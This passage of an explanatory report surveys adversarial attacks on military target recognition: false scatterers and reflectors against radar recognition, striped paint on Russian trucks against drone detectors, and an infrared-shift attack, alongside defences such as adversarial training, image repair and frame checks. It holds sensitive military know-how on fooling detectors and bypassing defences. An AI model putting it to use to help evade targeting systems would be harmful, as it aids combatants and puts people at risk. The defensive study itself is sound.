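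These rates are far below the 87.2 per cent that three scatterers achieved against a known network. The drop may be due more to not knowing the network than to having to simulate the vehicle for lack of radar images. In the 2022 tests, scatterers computed for one network fooled the others only 25.7 per cent of the time, although all the networks had been trained on the same real images. That is almost the same as the 26.25 per cent here, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different images.

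The test still favored the attacker in that each set of scatterers was made for a single known direction, as in SMGAA. Lemeire and colleagues removed that assumption but let the attacker learn from the defender's images. A real attacker would usually lack both the direction and the images, and neither study measures how well an attack would work under those conditions.

### Training the software on false scatterers

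The method that generates the attack can also help defend against it. Peng and colleagues (2022) trained AConvNet on images of vehicles with false scatterers added, using a fast version of SMGAA to compute new scatterers against the network as it improved. For comparison, they trained another copy in the same way on faint pixel changes generated with PGD, a standard method. The table shows the percentage of vehicles each copy identified correctly.

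| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| Pixel changes | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on scatterers made the network much better at resisting them and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than a percentage point. However, accuracy under pixel changes fell from 41.9 to 13.4 per cent. A radar operator who keeps the image data secure might accept that, since an opponent can more easily put metal in a field than edit the operator's files. Training on pixel changes, the usual defence for photographs, gave almost no protection against scatterers.

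Even so, the network trained on scatterers misidentified more than half of the vehicles with three scatterers. Its average confidence in wrong answers was 80.7 per cent instead of 91.0, too small a difference to serve as a warning. The test also covered only scatterers from SMGAA, many of which could sit in the shadow. A network that has learned to ignore objects in such impossible places may not cope as well with real reflectors on the vehicle, so a defender would do better to train on real reflectors placed there.

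### The missing measurement

No one has tried any of these attacks on a real radar. In a revision of their paper from about October 2026, Lemeire and colleagues write that no attack on SAR recognition has been "physically demonstrated". MSTAR and SAMPLE contain real radar images, but in every test a computer added the scatterers afterwards. The corner reflector is the best-supported part of the simulations, because Lemeire and colleagues based their model on 1995 work whose predictions closely matched measurements.

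The simulations model interactions between the reflectors and the vehicle less accurately. Lemeire and colleagues left out waves that bounce off the hull onto a reflector and back, which could add unplanned bright points. They also ignored that the vehicle can block the radar's view, so a reflector on the far side of a turret still appears in their images. They acknowledge that this may overstate how many directions the attack covers. In practice, the reflectors would also be slightly out of place, and the aircraft would stray from its planned path.

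An outdoor turntable would be a cheap way to start testing. Turning a vehicle in front of a fixed radar produces the same kind of image as flying the radar around the vehicle, and it allows precise control of the angle. Turntable tests could show within days whether the predicted bright points appear where they should and whether a few centimetres of error spoil the effect. Scale models are less convenient for radar than for cameras because the wavelength has to shrink with the model. A one-tenth-scale tank would need a radar with a wavelength of about 3 millimetres.

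A flight test could then use an ordinary airborne SAR and several vehicles of each type at more than one site. The aircraft would circle each vehicle with no reflectors, with well-aimed reflectors at random places, and with the same number of reflectors at the computed places. The people who chose the places should work only from simulated images and should not know the flight path. Another team should supply recognition software trained on that team's own radar images, and the software should identify the bare vehicles reliably before any reflectors are added. The organisers should also run software that searches the whole scene for vehicles, to check whether the reflectors make the target easier to detect.

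A small test would be enough if the simulations are roughly right. By the standard formula, about nine independent images of each arrangement would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 69.1 and 7.4 per cent. If the computed reflectors succeeded only 35 per cent of the time, as they did when the attacker had to work from simulated images, the test would need about 33 images of each arrangement. One circuit yields hundreds of images, but those from neighbouring angles are too similar to count as independent.

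If reflectors at the computed places work clearly better than reflectors at random ones, a few cheap pieces of metal can exploit a weakness in radar recognition, whatever the radar's height. If random places work just as well, the reflectors still interfere with the software, but as ordinary radar jamming, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

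## How quickly defenders can adapt

A pattern that works once may not keep working, because the defender can retrain the detector, repair each image before the detector runs, compare successive frames, add a second camera or ask a person to look. There has been a real case to debate from the war in Ukraine since late May 2026, when photographs appeared of Russian army trucks with bold black and white stripes.

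### The striped trucks

The photographs leave little doubt that the paint exists. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two patterns, one with roughly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of each truck, including the wheels and tyres.

The purpose of the stripes on Russian military trucks is less certain. Lenta.ru's *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026) describes pictures from a Telegram channel and says the stripes should stop a drone's software from matching the truck to its stored targets. Al-Manar's *الجيش الروسي يستخدم أساليب تمويه خاصة في مواجهة الطائرات المسيرة الحديثة*, a reprint from the Russian broadcaster RT, cites a Russian military channel, which says the paint might either stop the software from picking out the truck at all or make it misjudge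 whether the truck is military or civilian. Neither report quotes the Russian army on the paint.

The timing fits, because Ukraine was stepping up its drone strikes on supply trucks far behind the front. Some of these drones were Hornets, cheap American aircraft that use AI to help find targets. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, the operator reportedly selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it.

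Nobody has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports that Tochnyi, a group that analyses public images, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. That count does not separate striped trucks from plain ones, and the first photographs of striped trucks appeared late in the month.

Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when it laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Newdick's publication guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare sensor images with stored ones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Her remark is better evidence than anything published about the trucks because it describes how models behave, but it includes no figures and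 does not show that tyres ever saved an aircraft.

### Unfamiliar paint and optimised patterns

A detector learns from labelled pictures which colours, textures and shapes go with the word "truck". Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the stripes would certainly affect a detector whose training pictures contained none. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. His Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this weakness "brittleness". The software relies on very specific features and can fail when something unexpected hides them.

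An optimised pattern goes further, because its designer computes it to lower the detector's score. There is no sign that anyone computed the stripes this way. They make the truck look different from the training images, but without that optimisation the score might drop a lot, a little or not at all.

Some Ukrainian analysts expect zebra-stripe paint to have no effect on drones. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports their argument that navies designed dazzle paint to mislead optical rangefinders, that it worked only on large ships at long range, and that machine vision works on quite different principles. They are right about the history, but the paint could still confuse a detector if its training data doesn't include vehicles painted this way.

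Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, suggest that an unfamiliar object can disrupt detection even when it isn't optimised to do so. They pasted squares onto vehicles in the VisDrone images, each covering a fifth of the vehicle's box, and ran seven detectors small enough for a drone. By their measure, which averages over thresholds and vehicle types, plain grey squares succeeded 53 per cent of the time, random colours 55 per cent and optimised patches 84 per cent. The effect on average recall was milder. Recall fell from 0.82 to 0.65 with grey squares and to 0.40 with optimised patches, so the drop with grey squares was about two fifths as large.

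Plain squares affected cars least, which Pathak and colleagues attribute to the many cars in the training pictures. If they are right, a detector trained on many trucks should also detect oddly painted trucks more reliably. The figures are only a rough guide to the effect of paint, because a grey square covers part of the vehicle, while stripes leave the truck's outline and shadow in view.

### Operators and thermal cameras

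People can easily recognise a striped truck. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. *The Economist*, in a Spanish translation on Infobae, says that human pilots still fly most combat drones and that the markings are unlikely to fool them. Newdick adds that the stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to anyone who looks.

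But the stripes could still work earlier, during the search. If the software fails to flag a truck, the operator may never look at that part of the image. They should matter less once the operator has chosen a target. A typical tracker's template would include the stripes, so the paint would no longer be unfamiliar. (Whether the Hornet's tracker works this way is not public.)

Another answer is to use thermal cameras, which record the heat an object gives off, so they work at night and depend much less on its colour. Vesti.bg quotes Defence Express, a Ukrainian military publication, as saying that an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes. Newdick also expects infrared sensors to have less trouble, especially at longer wavelengths. In strong sun, black paint warms more than white, so the stripes could still appear faintly on a thermal image.

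### Retraining and the risk to civilians

Humphreys thinks that any one paint scheme would work for only a short time. He told RFE/RL that the software would need retraining on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start the cycle again. The swirls may already be such a change. Brave1's spokesman said that both sides were adapting and, according to *The Economist*, claimed without giving figures that Ukraine was adapting faster.

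A defender could retrain a detector faster by using rendered pictures than by waiting for photographs of each new pattern. This would involve covering three-dimensional models of the trucks in thousands of random patterns and training the detector on the results. If the detector learned to rely on shape, the next repainting might make little difference. Newdick notes that developers can already train such software quickly in simulation, but doubts whether this would work against an endless supply of patterns. The defender could also train the software to look for stripes, because few other vehicles on a battlefield have them.

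Each approach carries a risk for civilians. Dark green paint and the letter Z help to distinguish a Russian army truck from a civilian one of the same make, and a detector that has learned to ignore paint can't use those clues. De Cubber gives the example of software trained to find military buses, which should not also detect school buses. A detector taught to look for stripes could flag any vehicle with a similar design, such as the test models that British car makers disguise with zebra-like patterns.

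A small rise in the false alarm rate can matter a lot when most traffic is civilian. If 950 civilian and 50 military vehicles use a road, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles produces about 10 false alarms. If retraining raises that rate to 5 per cent, the number rises to about 48, nearly as many as there are military vehicles. The operator has to reject each false alarm, often from a small, blurred picture.

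### Finding a patch and filling it in

Defenders can also repair the image without changing the detector. A program searches the image for a suspicious region and blanks it out or fills it in before the detector runs. This suits drone operators who bought their detector and cannot retrain it.

Pathak and colleagues built a small network for this purpose. During training, the program:

1. takes a VisDrone picture and pastes squares of ordinary texture onto the vehicles;
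2. runs the network, which outputs a repaired picture;
3. compares each pixel with the original picture and adjusts the network to reduce the squared differences.

The network learns to replace any out-of-place texture with an estimate of the vehicle underneath, without ever training on an adversarial patch. This worked better than blanking out the patch, which leaves part of the vehicle missing from the image.

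The repair reduced the optimised patches' success rate from 84 to 59 per cent. Grey squares became about 13 per cent less effective and random ones about 21 per cent. The repair added only about 4 per cent to the processing time, so it is light enough to run on a drone. However, an optimised patch still did slightly more damage against defended detectors than a grey square did against undefended ones. In a proof of concept, Pathak and colleagues also showed the repair working on a printed patch on a toy car. They warn that it would probably miss patterns unlike its training textures. The patches in the main test targeted only the detectors, but an attacker with a copy of the repair network could optimise a pattern against both.

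*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine such defences on mostly ground-level pictures of people. The table shows five of the defences, with average precision measured across many kinds of patch and eleven detectors.

| Defence | Average precision for people | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – |
| SAC | 60.9% | 0.04 s |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 0.07 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 0.46 s |
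| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12 s |
| PAD | 76.1% | about 30 s |

Even SAC could not quite process video at 30 frames per second on the researchers' computer. NutNet could process about every third frame, and PAD would be useful only for stored images.

The researchers then designed patches to defeat each defence as well as the detector. PAD held up well and DIFFender did better than NutNet, while SAC was easy to bypass. The two slowest defences were therefore among the hardest to bypass, which is bad news for drones. PAD relies on a large, complex model, and DIFFender's method involves randomness, and both features make it harder for an attacker to calculate useful changes. (*The more recent* *AntiStyler* masks pixels with a "random" style and needs no training, and its designers present it as fast enough for real-time use.)

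In tests with printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and erased them, so it did worse than several simpler methods. Defenses can also miss patches that look natural. SAC made no difference against one such type, although these patches were also weaker attacks to begin with.

Retraining the defences on a wider range of patches helped, sometimes even with types they had not seen. Against one unseen type, it raised average precision from 4 to 71 per cent with SAC, but only from 18 to 22 per cent with another defence, Adyolo. This is the best available evidence on whether a defender must start again with each new pattern, and it is mixed.

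### Training the detector on patched images

The usual alternative to repairing images is adversarial training, which computes new attacks against the detector as it learns. It needs a lot of data and often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, looked for a less demanding method for operators who have only a few hundred labelled pictures of a site.

Researchers trained a YOLOv3 detector on the side-street pictures from Du and colleagues' experiment, kept 63 others for testing, and attacked it with optimised roof patches. The detector learned first from ordinary pictures of the street, then from pictures in which everything outside the cars' bounding boxes was black, so that it could not rely on the background, and finally from a mixture of the two. In all three phases, the program put patches of random colours on the cars so that the detector would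 learn to find cars with something on the roof.

The table adds these steps one at a time. The middle columns give the average objectness score for the cars with no patch, with a patch made for the original detector, and with a patch made for the retrained detector. The last column reflects false alarms.

| Training | No patch | Patch for original detector | Patch for retrained detector | Average precision, no patch |
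|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street pictures | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| + simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| + random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| + black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| + mixed pictures | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Training on black backgrounds made the detector much harder to fool, but also made it draw boxes around almost anything that wasn't black. The mixed pictures removed most of these false alarms and kept the detector hard to fool. The full method also beat PAD, with which the cars' average score was 0.48 against the patch for the original detector.

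The result is encouraging because the detector never trained on an optimised patch. It needed hundreds of pictures, whereas Humphreys expects a striped truck to require thousands. However, a roof patch changes much less of the vehicle than a full coat of paint. On pictures of real cars with printed patches, the detector scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.38 after ordinary retraining. These patches were not the hardest test, because they were designed for the original detector.

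The protection is incomplete. Wang and colleagues tried several other ways of computing a patch against their own defence, and the strongest lowered the average score to 0.48, just under the usual threshold of 0.5. Motion blur was also costly. It reduced the defended detector's score for cars without patches from 0.92 to 0.65, while the ordinarily retrained detector stayed at 0.95. A drone moves all the time, so this matters more than it would for a camera on a balcony. (In separate tests on drone pictures of a car park, the defended detector did well, scoring 0.71 against patches made for it.)

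The objectness scores may also make ordinary retraining look less effective than it is. After the detector was retrained with simulated weather, a patch made against it cut the cars' average score to 0.14, but average precision was still 0.95 because the cars scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture. At this one site, lowering the detection threshold would have recovered most of them. An operator could do that in seconds, but it would be riskier for a drone flying over changing ground, where other objects might also score 0.14.

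Training a detector on one threat can leave it vulnerable to another, as happened with the radar network trained on false scatterers. But Wang and colleagues tested patches around the car as well as on its roof, and the defended detector kept an average score of 0.78.

### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat them in the cases they cover. ObjectSeeker, for example, draws many lines across the picture. For each line, it blanks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest. If the patch lies on the blanked side, it cannot affect that run, so the detector may find an object that it missed in the full picture. ObjectSeeker then adds that object to the results.

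The guarantee holds only if enough of the object remains visible after the program blanks out the patch, which is a problem for a car only 15 pixels long. It gives no protection against a full wrap or a striped truck, where the pattern covers the whole object. The proof also assumes a limit on the number of patches, but a car park might contain dozens.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision on ground-level pictures of people from 32 to 69 per cent with one patch in the scene. NutNet, which has no guarantee, reached 87 per cent. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches. Randomised smoothing, another approach, combines the detector's outputs for many noisy copies of an image. Wang and colleagues call it impractical because it can need thousands of runs per frame. A drone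 operator would therefore lose much speed and average performance in exchange for a guarantee that covers few of the patterns likely to appear.

### Checking that frames agree

A car that vanishes from one video frame and returns in the next is suspicious. Software can predict where each bounding box should appear and compare the prediction with the detector's output. When they disagree, it can raise an alarm or keep the old box. Woo and Lee recommend such checks for aerial video, along with a search for abnormal patterns on vehicles, but they tested neither.

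Comparing detection boxes across frames should work well against a pattern that fails every few frames. It does little if the detector never finds the vehicle, because there is no earlier box to compare. A truck already striped when it comes into view could pass without any inconsistency. An attacker can also design a pattern to pass the check, as FlyTrap did by making its false boxes shrink smoothly.

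Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, monitored the reasons for a drone's decisions, rather than bounding boxes, to detect attacks. Their simulated drone used a neural network and a depth camera to fly through obstacle courses. Small digital changes to the depth images cut the share of courses it completed from 97 to 35 per cent.

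The monitor estimates how much each input contributed to the drone's speed and turning. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much the output changes when an input is added to different combinations of the others. An attack can alter these contributions even when the image looks normal. One version examined the contributions as a picture and classified 80 per cent of cases correctly. Another tracked values from inside the network over ten time steps. It classified 91 per cent correctly and ran faster than the first, quickly enough for real-time use.

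Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, which matter differently to an operator. If the second monitor were wrong in 9 per cent of normal cases and checked once a second, it would raise about five false alarms a minute. A drone that stopped at every alarm would be of little use. The operator could wait for several alarms in a row, but the drone would then fly further before anyone reacted.

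### Adding an infrared camera

Many drones carry both an ordinary camera and an infrared one, and some detectors combine their images. If a printed pattern affects only the ordinary camera's image, the infrared image should still reveal the vehicle. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack called CamoShift that seems to defeat this defence.

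CamoShift has two parts. The first is a patch that looks like rust, dried mud or ordinary camouflage. A separate program, trained on pairs of visible and infrared pictures, estimates how the patch would look in infrared. The second part moves the vehicle in the infrared image by erasing it, filling in the background and pasting it back up to 12, 24 or 48 pixels away in each direction, depending on the vehicle's size.

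The shift works because these detectors rely on both cameras showing the vehicle in the same place. Suppose a detector averages one score from each camera, and the vehicle scores 0.8 in both. If the vehicle's position shifts in the infrared image, its old position might score only 0.1 in infrared, and the average drops to 0.45. The scores are reversed at the new position, so neither position reaches a threshold of 0.5, although each camera shows the vehicle clearly.

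Zhu and colleagues counted a success only if the detector drew no matching box at either position. On DroneVehicle, a collection of paired drone images, a patch designed to fool the COMO detector succeeded 64 per cent of the time and cut mAP from 88 to 22 per cent. The same patch succeeded 78 per cent of the time against YOLOv8 and 87 per cent against C2Former. Adversarial training reduced its success rate against YOLOv8 to 52 per cent, while two methods of cleaning the data barely helped.

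These figures do not show that paint can defeat a pair of cameras, because no patch can move a vehicle's heat to another place. Zhu and colleagues say the shift represents the mismatch that arises when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. That mismatch can occur, but it would not affect a parked truck filmed by a hovering drone. The attacker also does not control it, whereas the program selects the shift that does the most damage.

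The study's breakdown gives a fairer idea of what a patch could do. Against COMO, the camouflaged patch without the shift succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and a more conspicuous version 53 per cent. These are still digital results that depend on an estimate of how the patch would look in infrared. A real attacker could try materials that block heat, or colours that warm up differently in the sun, as some earlier attacks did.

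The same experiment gives some support for using a second camera. Random patches succeeded only 3 to 5 per cent of the time on DroneVehicle, far less than in Pathak and colleagues' tests with an ordinary camera. The patches and measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that unoptimised paint rarely fools both cameras together. An operator worried about CamoShift could also run a separate detector on each camera and accept a box from either. In the example above, both detectors would still give the vehicle 0.8. This approach would produce more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, and their errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags about 4 per cent.

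### Retraining times and truck losses

Whether Humphreys's cycle or Brave1's confidence is closer to the truth depends on two delays. Let r be the number of days from the first sight of a new pattern until retrained software reaches the drones, and p the number of days between repaints. If each pattern is equally unfamiliar to the software, the paint works for about r/p of the time, or all the time if r is larger than p. If retraining takes ten days, the paint works a sixth of the time when the Russians repaint every sixty days, and all the time when they repaint every ten.

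Ukraine would know r and Russia would know p, but neither has published its figure. The most useful record would show when each new pattern appeared, how many pictures were used for retraining and when the new software reached the drones. It would also show how often the old and new software flagged striped trucks, plain trucks and civilian vehicles in the same footage. If training on the straight stripes also made the swirls easier to detect, each repaint would protect the trucks for less time than the last, and the formula would overstate the value of the paint.

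Losses are harder to interpret. The army might paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, which would make the stripes look useless, or those in units with better air defences, which would make the stripes look effective. A fair comparison needs striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks, with a record of which drones searched for targets automatically. If drones normally hit 10 per cent of trucks in a month and stripes halved that, the comparison would need about 430 trucks of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

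Researchers could measure how quickly defenders can adapt without waiting for either army. They could paint stripes on one of two identical trucks, film both from a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras, and run detectors trained on aerial images on the footage. Swapping the trucks' positions and filming again would control for differences in the background. They could then retrain the detectors on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 pictures of the striped truck, repaint it in swirls and test again, including a few hundred civilian trucks in the footage to count false alarms.
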